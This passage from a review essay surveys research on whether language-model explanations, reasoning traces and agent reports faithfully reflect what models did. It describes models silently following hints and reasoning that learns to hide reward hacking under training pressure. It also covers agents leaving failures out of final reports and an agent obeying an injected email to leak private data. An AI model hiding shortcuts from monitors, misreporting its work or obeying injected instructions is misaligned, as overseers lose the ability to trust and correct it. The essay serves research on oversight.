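*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws the distinction as two routes:

question → reasoning trace → answer

question → answer

On the first route, the question affects the answer only through the trace. The second route bypasses the trace, but a model that takes it can still write a trace that looks sensible. A model may also use both. For example, the Aurora's position on the list might have led the agent to look up that hotel's merits first, and those merits might then have settled the choice. The agent's explanation would then be partly faithful, but it would leave out the effect of the list position, which the manager needs to know about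 to correct the agent.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count this sort of incompleteness as unfaithfulness. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of traces failed the hint test. Replacing the failed traces with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many experiments, and 60% of the time in one, so those traces had influenced some answers even though they omitted the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence passed through traces that never mentioned it.

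Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out for lack of room. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention about 90% of the time, and a user normally sees one trace. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

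Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from a trace does not make the rest of the trace false. Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

The most consistent finding across the tests is that models are less likely to hide their use of a hint when using it is difficult. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues with 11 models. Some hints stated an answer, while others required the model to calculate it. When the hint stated the answer, every model silently followed it more often than it would have given that answer anyway, with differences of 3 to 38 percentage points. When the hint required calculation,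 the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot found that models that used such a hint wrote out how they had decoded it, apparently because they needed the trace to do the calculation.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the trace more as a scratchpad for working through a problem than as a model's account of its reasoning. Overseers can learn a lot from a scratchpad without assuming it is complete. So the manager should expect to learn more from the trace about how the agent fitted three connecting flights together than about why it chose a hotel.

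This advantage would shrink if models no longer had to write down their intermediate steps. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

### Explanations trained to please

Training can also make explanations less faithful. During training, models sometimes take shortcuts that raise their score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does nothing useful. Google studied such shortcuts in a training run where the score also depended on the model's written reasoning.

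Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts.

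The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. In a comparable run where the scoring did not include the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the change.

The same thing could happen if developers train explanations on users' ratings. A manager who reads "I chose it because it was first on your list" will probably give it a low rating. Training on that rating could teach the agent to choose hotels sensibly, but it could also teach the agent to keep choosing the first hotel and mention location and reviews instead, which is a much smaller change. Users can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so their ratings measure how plausible it is. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations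 an ethical issue.

Developers can fail to keep the reasoning out of the training score. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's admission that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces to the score while it was training its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. Scoring only the final answer may not protect the reasoning either, since *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that pressure on a model's visible output can spread to its reasoning.

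Developers can instead reward models for faithful reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that makes models more likely to name the hint that changed their answer. Such training may not make explanations more faithful in general, because a model could learn only to mention hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

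### Checking reasons against the model

In principle, researchers can compare a model's stated reason with its internal calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out steps that appeared to lead to 4. The researchers traced which internal signals contributed to each step and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because it would give 4. Jia and Mu point out that this kind of tracing takes a lot of work and has covered only individual examples.

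Karvonen and colleagues looked for a test that would work on thousands of ordinary cases. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the question were changed. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma-3-27B read some code and misstated the range of numbers that one function could produce. A second model, acting as investigator, gave a possible explanation: the names "max" and "min" in the code were causing the mistake. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

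The researchers then tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read. They asked a language model to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that they had deliberately trained into a model, so they may still be useful for other purposes.

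Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of questions they had not been trained on. The results were mixed when the researchers trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is what the office manager would want.

For some tasks, developers can again put a known reason into words. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The manager's agent could write a rule that selects the best-reviewed hotel within two kilometres of the client, and ordinary software could apply it. That rule would be the true reason for the choice, and the order of the list would not matter unless two hotels tied. The rule would not explain why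 the agent chose two kilometres, and many requests are too open-ended to turn into a program.

### Explanation as a conversation

Language models can adapt an explanation to the person who asks, which earlier systems did badly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to teach them over the course of a conversation, so that they form a better mental model of the AI. The model would also volunteer explanations and suggest what to look at next.

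One of their imagined examples is a chess program that has discovered ideas no human player knows. It learns through conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with the slower build-up of a position, and it sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. This resembles the way people explain things to one another more closely than a fixed report does.

The obvious objection is that a model that can infer what a user believes can also infer what would persuade that user. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on the model being cooperative. They think methods that examine a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses, such as checking it for deception. They add that even if a model isn't trying to mislead, its representation of the user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. For instance, it might give an anxious manager a more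 reassuring account than it gives a sceptical one.

In model reconciliation, every correction the robot gives must agree with its own model of its task. This safeguard is hard to apply to language models, because they generally have no separate model that anyone could check their explanations against.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A model that was misleading the researchers would have to keep its answers consistent with changes they could observe. Kim and colleagues do not report a trial of this idea.

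They also expect such conversations to be hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are the same. It would still be useful to test whether users can predict the model's behaviour. After a long, helpful talk about hotels, the manager could shuffle the list again and guess which one the agent will pick. If the talk has convinced her that the agent weighs location against reviews, she will often be wrong.

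## Explaining long runs of language-model agents

An office manager can test an agent's explanation of one hotel choice by shuffling the list of hotels and asking again. This is much harder after the agent has worked for an hour, because the result depends on many choices, and earlier choices affect later ones. Researchers have therefore turned to the execution trace, the record of the agent's steps. But traces are often too long to read, and people who read them can still miss the step that mattered.

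### One run in five steps

Suppose an analyst at a city's transport department asks an agent to use the latest figures to find out whether a new bus lane has made buses faster, and to add the answer to a briefing.

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Search | Found two files of journey times but could not open the newer one |
| Read | Opened the older file, which covers one month before the lane opened and one month after |
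| Choose a method | Compared average journey times, leaving out journeys of more than an hour |
| Edit a file | Wrote in the briefing that journeys had become 12% shorter |
| Report | Told the analyst that the lane had cut journey times by 12% and that the briefing was ready |

The average fell from 25 minutes to 22, a drop of 12%. But very long journeys had become more common since the lane opened, and with those included, the average was 26 minutes in both months.

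A method such as SHAP could score the words the model was processing when it wrote "12%" in its report. The highest score would probably go to the "12%" already in the briefing. This would be accurate but unhelpful, because the agent had put that figure there itself. The analyst would have to trace the figure back through the calculation to the decision to leave out long journeys, which needs its own explanation. Scores for all five steps would not show which step changed the outcome. They would also leave out the contents of the newer file, which were never among the inputs.

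In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared scores of this kind with an analysis of traces. For single predictions, they trained a simple model and a small neural network to separate advertisements for IT jobs from others, then tested whether the ranking of influential words stayed the same when they altered the data slightly. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the simple model and 0.61 for the neural network.

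The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. A language model assessed each trace on six criteria, such as whether the agent had chosen suitable tools and kept consistent track of the situation. The model was not told whether the run had succeeded.

On the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The abstract reports this difference of 36 percentage points as a 49% relative reduction in the probability of success. The sample is small and the counts are not quite consistent. The percentages imply 31 successful runs, but the paper elsewhere counts 28.

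The pattern did not hold for the web tasks, where losing track was about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. The agent chose an unsuitable tool in 48% of failed web runs and in no successful one, but only two runs succeeded. These results are also correlations, so a difficult task could cause both the fault and the failure.

To connect the two approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six judgements, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP produced a sensible ranking of the faults across all runs but could not show where any particular run went wrong. This was a weak test, because the six judgements contained no information about individual steps. The bus example gives a better reason to doubt that scoring one prediction can explain a long run.

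### Turning the trace into a report

People could ask a language model to read the trace and explain it. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, found that this often produces unfaithful explanations, and built a method that works in stages:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
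2. A language model splits the user's request into requirements that someone could check separately.
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes which entries in the trace support them.
4. Software rejects any proposal that does not point to a suitable entry, then applies fixed rules to compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
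5. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative and may use nothing outside the report.

The analyst asked for the latest figures, for example. The agent did its analysis as though it had them, but nothing in the trace shows that it did, so the report would label that requirement "ungrounded". The journey times from before and after the opening came from a file, so that requirement would be labelled "externally grounded". A requirement supported only by the agent's own notes would be "self grounded", which shows that the agent wrote something down but not that it was true. Other labels cover the opposite mistake, such as when the agent searches again for a date it has already found.

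Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three agents. Each agent had attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two had also attempted 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. The researchers compared the method with having the same language model fill in the whole report in one go or explain the raw trace without a report.

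A human annotator wrote a reference report for each of 32 traces. The staged method correctly reproduced 82% of the entries in these reports on average, compared with 6% when the model filled in the report in one go. Any error in an entry made the whole entry count as wrong, which partly explains the 6%. The staged method scored lower, at 64%, on traces from the one agent that the researchers had not built themselves.

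People then rated the narratives.

| How the model produced the narrative | Includes the essential information | Good explanation overall |
|---|---|---|
| From the staged report | 94% | 97% |
| From a report filled in at one go | 48% | 55% |
| Directly from the trace | 73% | 31% |

The direct explanations were the most deceptive. Raters thought most included the essential information, but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace. The model also failed to produce a direct explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for it to process.

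A second language model was a poor substitute for the human raters. Of the 23 direct explanations that both rated for overall quality, the model approved 83% and the human raters approved 22%. The model did much better at judging faithfulness when it could compare a narrative with the staged report, and it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful.

These ratings show that the narratives match the traces, but not that they help anyone notice a wrong answer. The method does not check whether the agent's answer is correct, and it cannot explain anything the agent's software did not record. Also, every requirement in the experiments came from the user's request. The analyst did not mention long journeys in her request, so the narrative might describe the decision to leave them out, but no label would warn her about it.

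### Finding what prompted an action

Once the analyst notices that decision, she may want to know what led to it. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions, including when nothing has obviously failed. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund, acting on a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The customer may be delighted, so a search for errors would find nothing.

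Their method replays the run to the model one event at a time and calculates how probable the action is after each event. If *a* is the action and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the events, the gain from event *i* is

*g*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ) − log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the older file contains a note that last year's report left out journeys of more than an hour. With invented probabilities, the calculation for the agent's decision to do the same would be:

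| Events replayed so far | Probability of the action | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 1% | |
| The request and the list of files | 1% | 0 |
| The request, the list and the older file | 40% | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.01) = 3.7 |

The older file has by far the largest gain, so the method then scores each sentence in it:

drop = log *p*(*a* | everything so far) − log *p*(*a* | everything so far except the sentence)

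hold = log *p*(*a* | the sentence alone) − log *p*(*a* | everything so far)

If removing the note lowers the probability from 40% to 2%, the note's drop is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.02), or 3.0. If the note alone gives a probability of 10%, its hold is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.40), or −1.4. The two add up to 1.6. A sentence listing the bus routes might have a drop of zero and a hold of −4.4. From these scores, the analyst would learn that the agent had probably copied last year's practice, and could instruct it not to do so.

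In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, a financial assistant told to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier message about earning $800 with the help of an expensive laptop. In a third case, an agent sent private information to an outsider, and the method gave the highest score to a sentence in an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. When an agent sensibly moved a delivery from the front door to the garage, the method traced the decision to a record of heavy rain. The method finds what influenced the agent, but a person still has to decide whether that was a good reason.

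The researchers tested the method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only removed sentences.

Agreement with the annotators is evidence that an attribution is plausible, but not that it is faithful to what caused the agent's action. The annotators inferred the causes from the text, so a method that found a real but surprising influence would have scored lower. A stronger test would be to delete the sentence identified as the influence, rerun the agent from that point and see whether it acts differently.

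The gains also depend on the order of events. If the request and the file both mentioned last year's practice, the request would get most of the credit because it came first, even if the file alone would have been enough. Shapley values would avoid this, but a long run has too many orders to try, and most of them would make no sense as a sequence of events.

### Showing the choices that nobody requested

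An analyst who doesn't know that the agent left out long journeys has no reason to ask why. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, then found a mistake in how it had carried out one part. A third caught a faulty line of code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the results looked suspicious to an expert.

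All 12 participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One became less willing to give agents long tasks after an agent's hidden choices caused trouble. Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which displays a run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Its branches include the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the recorded reasons. Users can follow links from a result back to the decisions behind it.

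In one study, 14 researchers each reviewed one long agent run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. The median rating for how well participants could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas, compared with 12.0 without it.

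The ordinary log contained the same rejected and postponed directions, so Atlas helped by making them easier to find. But the results are participants' ratings of their own understanding, and the study did not measure how many of the agent's decisions they could correctly identify. The recorded reasons may also not reflect why the agent made its decisions, as with any explanation a language model writes.

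*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a chat panel designed to show people such choices while the agent is still working. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, placed it beside the agent's own chat panel. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the user did not specify, and suggests other directions to explore. Users can ask it questions without altering the agent's work.

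Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar, half of them to make short videos and half to build small web applications. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| "I considered alternatives I would not have thought of on my own" (1–7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |
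| "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" (1–7) | 5 | 6 |

The differences in alternatives considered and mental demand were statistically significant, but the difference in noticing unrequested choices was not (*p* = 0.242). That is disappointing because Sidecar was designed partly to reveal such choices, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest effect. In interviews, six participants said that Sidecar had helped them discover unwanted decisions during the run. One realised what kind of game the agent was building in time to change it, but when working without Sidecar had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

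Pu and colleagues did not test the chat and the lists separately, so either could explain the increased attention. Participants put some of the extra mental effort into thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and some into working out what the suggestions meant. One designer did not care which algorithm the agent chose but wanted to know where it got the spacing and the font. A list's usefulness therefore depends on which decisions the user cares about as well as which ones the agent made.

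*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people defer to an agent's unrequested choices. The paper distinguishes a result that is valid for the task as the user worded it from one that is valid for that user. For example, leaving out long bus journeys may be defensible, but it is wrong for an analyst who wants to know about delays. Even an agent that makes no mistakes can choose a valid method that does not suit the user.

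The study involved 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. They considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and what determines which capuchin monkeys win a fight. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants gave an estimate, reviewed either a single analysis or several, and then gave a new estimate. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. When participants saw several, a grid showed which choices had led to each result.

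The researchers measured deference by how far people moved towards the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6. Showing several analyses reduced the weight by 0.28 on average, with an uncertainty interval from 0.15 to 0.41. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent 138 seconds longer on the review and rated the material 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale.

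Few participants thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis, and another ten mentioned trying different variables or models in general terms. This is a problem for any display that shows what the agent did and relies on the user to think of what else it could have done.

The experiment probably shows the benefit at its largest, because the single result was always extreme. An agent that happened to choose a method with a less extreme result would mislead people less. Experts designed all nine analyses, although participants believed an AI had produced them. An agent that proposed its own alternatives might include bad ones and would need extra computing time to run them.

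Showing people more than three alternatives may not help much. Nine analyses reduced the weight of advice by 0.08 more than three did, but the interval for this difference runs from a reduction of 0.25 to an increase of 0.10. A short list also suits long runs better, since runs in the Atlas study contained an average of 28 postponed or rejected options. Asking people to think harder about all of them would add to the fatigue that already makes agents difficult to supervise.

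### What the final report leaves out

Many users will read only an agent's final message. This message is also an explanation, because users rely on it to learn what the agent did and why the result looks as it does. In the bus example, the agent reported that the lane had cut journey times by 12% and that the briefing was ready. It did not mention the file it could not open or the journeys it left out, so the analyst would assume the figure came from all the latest data.

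Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a school trip. The agent returns a price that matches the website, but it has assumed that all the students live in the state. The teacher discovers the assumption only on arrival, when the group has to pay a surcharge. Young found similar omissions in tests of single answers, which often left out a hint that the model had mentioned in its reasoning trace.

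Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements. The analyst could check the 12% against the data, but nothing in the message would prompt her to ask about a second file. Some omissions are easy to find in the trace, because a failed attempt to open a file leaves an entry. Software could list such failures and check whether the final message mentions each one. It would be harder to detect that the agent had left out long journeys, because that step worked as the agent intended. Deciding whether to report it requires judging what the analyst would want to know.

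The analyst could ask the agent to end every report with a list of the data it could not get, the data it excluded and the methods it considered but did not use. The agent would still choose what to include, so before relying on its reports, she would need to compare some of them with their traces.

### When several agents share the work

Suppose one agent finds the data, a second analyses it and a third writes the briefing. The first agent records that it could not open the newer file, but passes on the older file without mentioning this. The other two agents then work correctly with the older file, and the third can write a complete and accurate account of its own work that doesn't mention the problem. To find the omission, a reviewer has to compare what each agent recorded with what it passed on.

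When a group of agents fails, an explanation has to identify the agent at fault as well as the step. Suh and colleagues describe AgenTracer, a system that looks for both. Qian and colleagues cite a benchmark on which general-purpose language models struggled to locate the exact step. Vineis and colleagues cite research in which judging multi-agent systems only by their results missed failures caused by contaminated information. These failures were visible only in the traces.

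When agents work at the same time, their actions don't form a single sequence. A method that replays a run one event at a time would have to follow the order in which each agent received information, which may differ from the order in which events happened. A graph that links each result to its sources suits such runs better than a chronological log. But the evidence for the methods described here comes from agents working alone, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to groups of agents.

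The user's attention also becomes scarcer. Four participants in the Sidecar study already ran several agents at once on different tasks, and two sometimes gave the same request to several agents to compare the results. Pu and colleagues suggest a display that covers all the agents and directs the user to the run that most needs attention. The software would then choose which runs the user doesn't look at, so users would need to know how it chooses them.

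## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation improves reliance only if it changes which of an AI's answers people accept, not just how many. Researchers have run many experiments on this, mostly with single answers, such as a prediction or a solved puzzle, and rarely with an agent's long runs.

### What earlier studies found

DARPA's programme produced a large body of early evidence. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek count about 12,700 participants in its user studies. People preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. Some teams found explanations especially useful when the AI was wrong, as DARPA had hoped. But the teams worked on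 different problems, so it is hard to know how far that result generalises.

In a widely cited 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and answering logic questions. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. People with AI advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI, which researchers call complementary performance, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiment, therefore wrote in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that it was unclear whether the explanations added anything.

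Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is rare even apart from explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better.

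*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find new studies, read them and extract the results. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that human-AI teams have become worse. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, but both show how hard it is for people to know when to overrule an AI that is usually better than they are.

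### Puzzles and law questions

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of the answer it comes with. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments, paying university students in technical subjects for each correct answer. Two of the experiments used visual puzzles in which the solver completes a patterned grid by choosing the missing figure from eight options.

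In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each stage. The explanation was either a short text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's score.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
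| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Both gains were statistically significant. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

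The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. That figure was roughly the average of one model's 87.9% score on a standard test set and another's 62.5% score on the experiment's own 16 puzzles. In a further analysis of 206 trials, the reported percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108, or 52%. Participants who doubted the 76% figure therefore had good reason to. After seeing the AI's answer, they were about as accurate in those trials as they would have been if they had always accepted it.

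The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten difficult puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw AI answers, six in ten of which were right, and scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. These four groups did not differ significantly from one another, so most of the improvement again came from seeing the AI's answers.

The groups seemed to reach similar scores in different ways. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but replaced only 16.2% of its wrong answers with the right one. People who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. The difference in correction rates across the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055). Even the group that saw probabilities scored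 only 60.5%, compared with the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Probabilities may be more useful to software that decides when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the probabilities of its top two options were far enough apart, and had otherwise used the participant's answer. They did this calculation afterwards on the same participants' responses, so the result needs testing with new people.

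The groups relied on different AIs, which weakens the comparison. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations for the group that read explanations. DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles, supplied the answers for the groups that saw heat maps and probabilities. The explanation group may have recovered from fewer errors because Claude's errors were harder to spot.

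In the third experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six of them. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations. Another set, written by human experts, came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
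|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations clearly helped. People who read them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. Probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

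This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among the recent experiments, but it is narrow. The recovery rates correspond to 38 successes in 80 attempts with the model's explanations and 22 in 80 with the answer alone, and all the attempts involved the same four mistakes. Other mistakes might have been harder to detect. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them, but the difference in accuracy is large enough that this probably does not matter.

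Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the kind of support to the task. They changed the paper's title and conclusion between versions, so this advice is best treated as provisional. They also acknowledge that the puzzle and law experiments differed in the task, the models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

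### Problems that people cannot solve

Participants in Cohen and colleagues' study could attempt the questions themselves. Palod and colleagues studied what happens when people have to depend on the explanation. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed them AI answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. The AI was right half the time, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

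| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Justification of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

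Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust, the share of answers people accepted as correct that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full trace widened it as much as the arguments for and against did.

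The two-sided arguments, the summaries and, by a very small margin, the full traces all led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, although Palod and colleagues state that only the two-sided arguments had this effect. They suggest that the answer alone scored badly because people with limited knowledge had no way to judge it. If so, the explanations must have been informative, since they gave people some way to judge the answer.

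A justification that argues only for the AI's answer may lead people to accept slightly more wrong answers (58% compared with 54%), and arguments on both sides may lead them to accept fewer (47%). But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences amount to about four and seven answers and could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of right answers rose more, from 60% to about 75%, when people saw a trace or a justification.

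The effect of explanations also depended on what people already knew. When people said they did not know how to solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with a reasoning trace. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they did best with the answer alone, judging 80% correctly. There were few judgements of this second kind, but it makes sense that someone who already knows the answer gains little from an argument about it.

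People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated 83% of the one-sided justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written the justifications afterwards. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7% compared with 55.8%). A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with an unhelpful trace were wrong.

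### Persuasion and perceived trust

If explanations work partly by persuasion, more persuasive ones might do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a person's profile and predicted either whether the person earned more than a certain amount or whether they would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants found out whether they had been right.

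No style of explanation significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive raised reliance less, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. That would explain how people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves.

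Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading explanations in the two persuasive styles (22.5% and 23.8%) than after seeing the prediction alone (30.0%) or with a neutral explanation (31.2%), but the difference was not significant. The results agree with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which, according to Marusich and colleagues, shows that explanations often add no benefit beyond that of the prediction.

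A small study seems to point the other way. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues had language models estimate how much one member of an online community trusts another, based on trust ratings that connect the two through other members. They asked 20 volunteers to make 12 such estimates, both with and without a model's written reasoning. The volunteers were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident when they had the reasoning.

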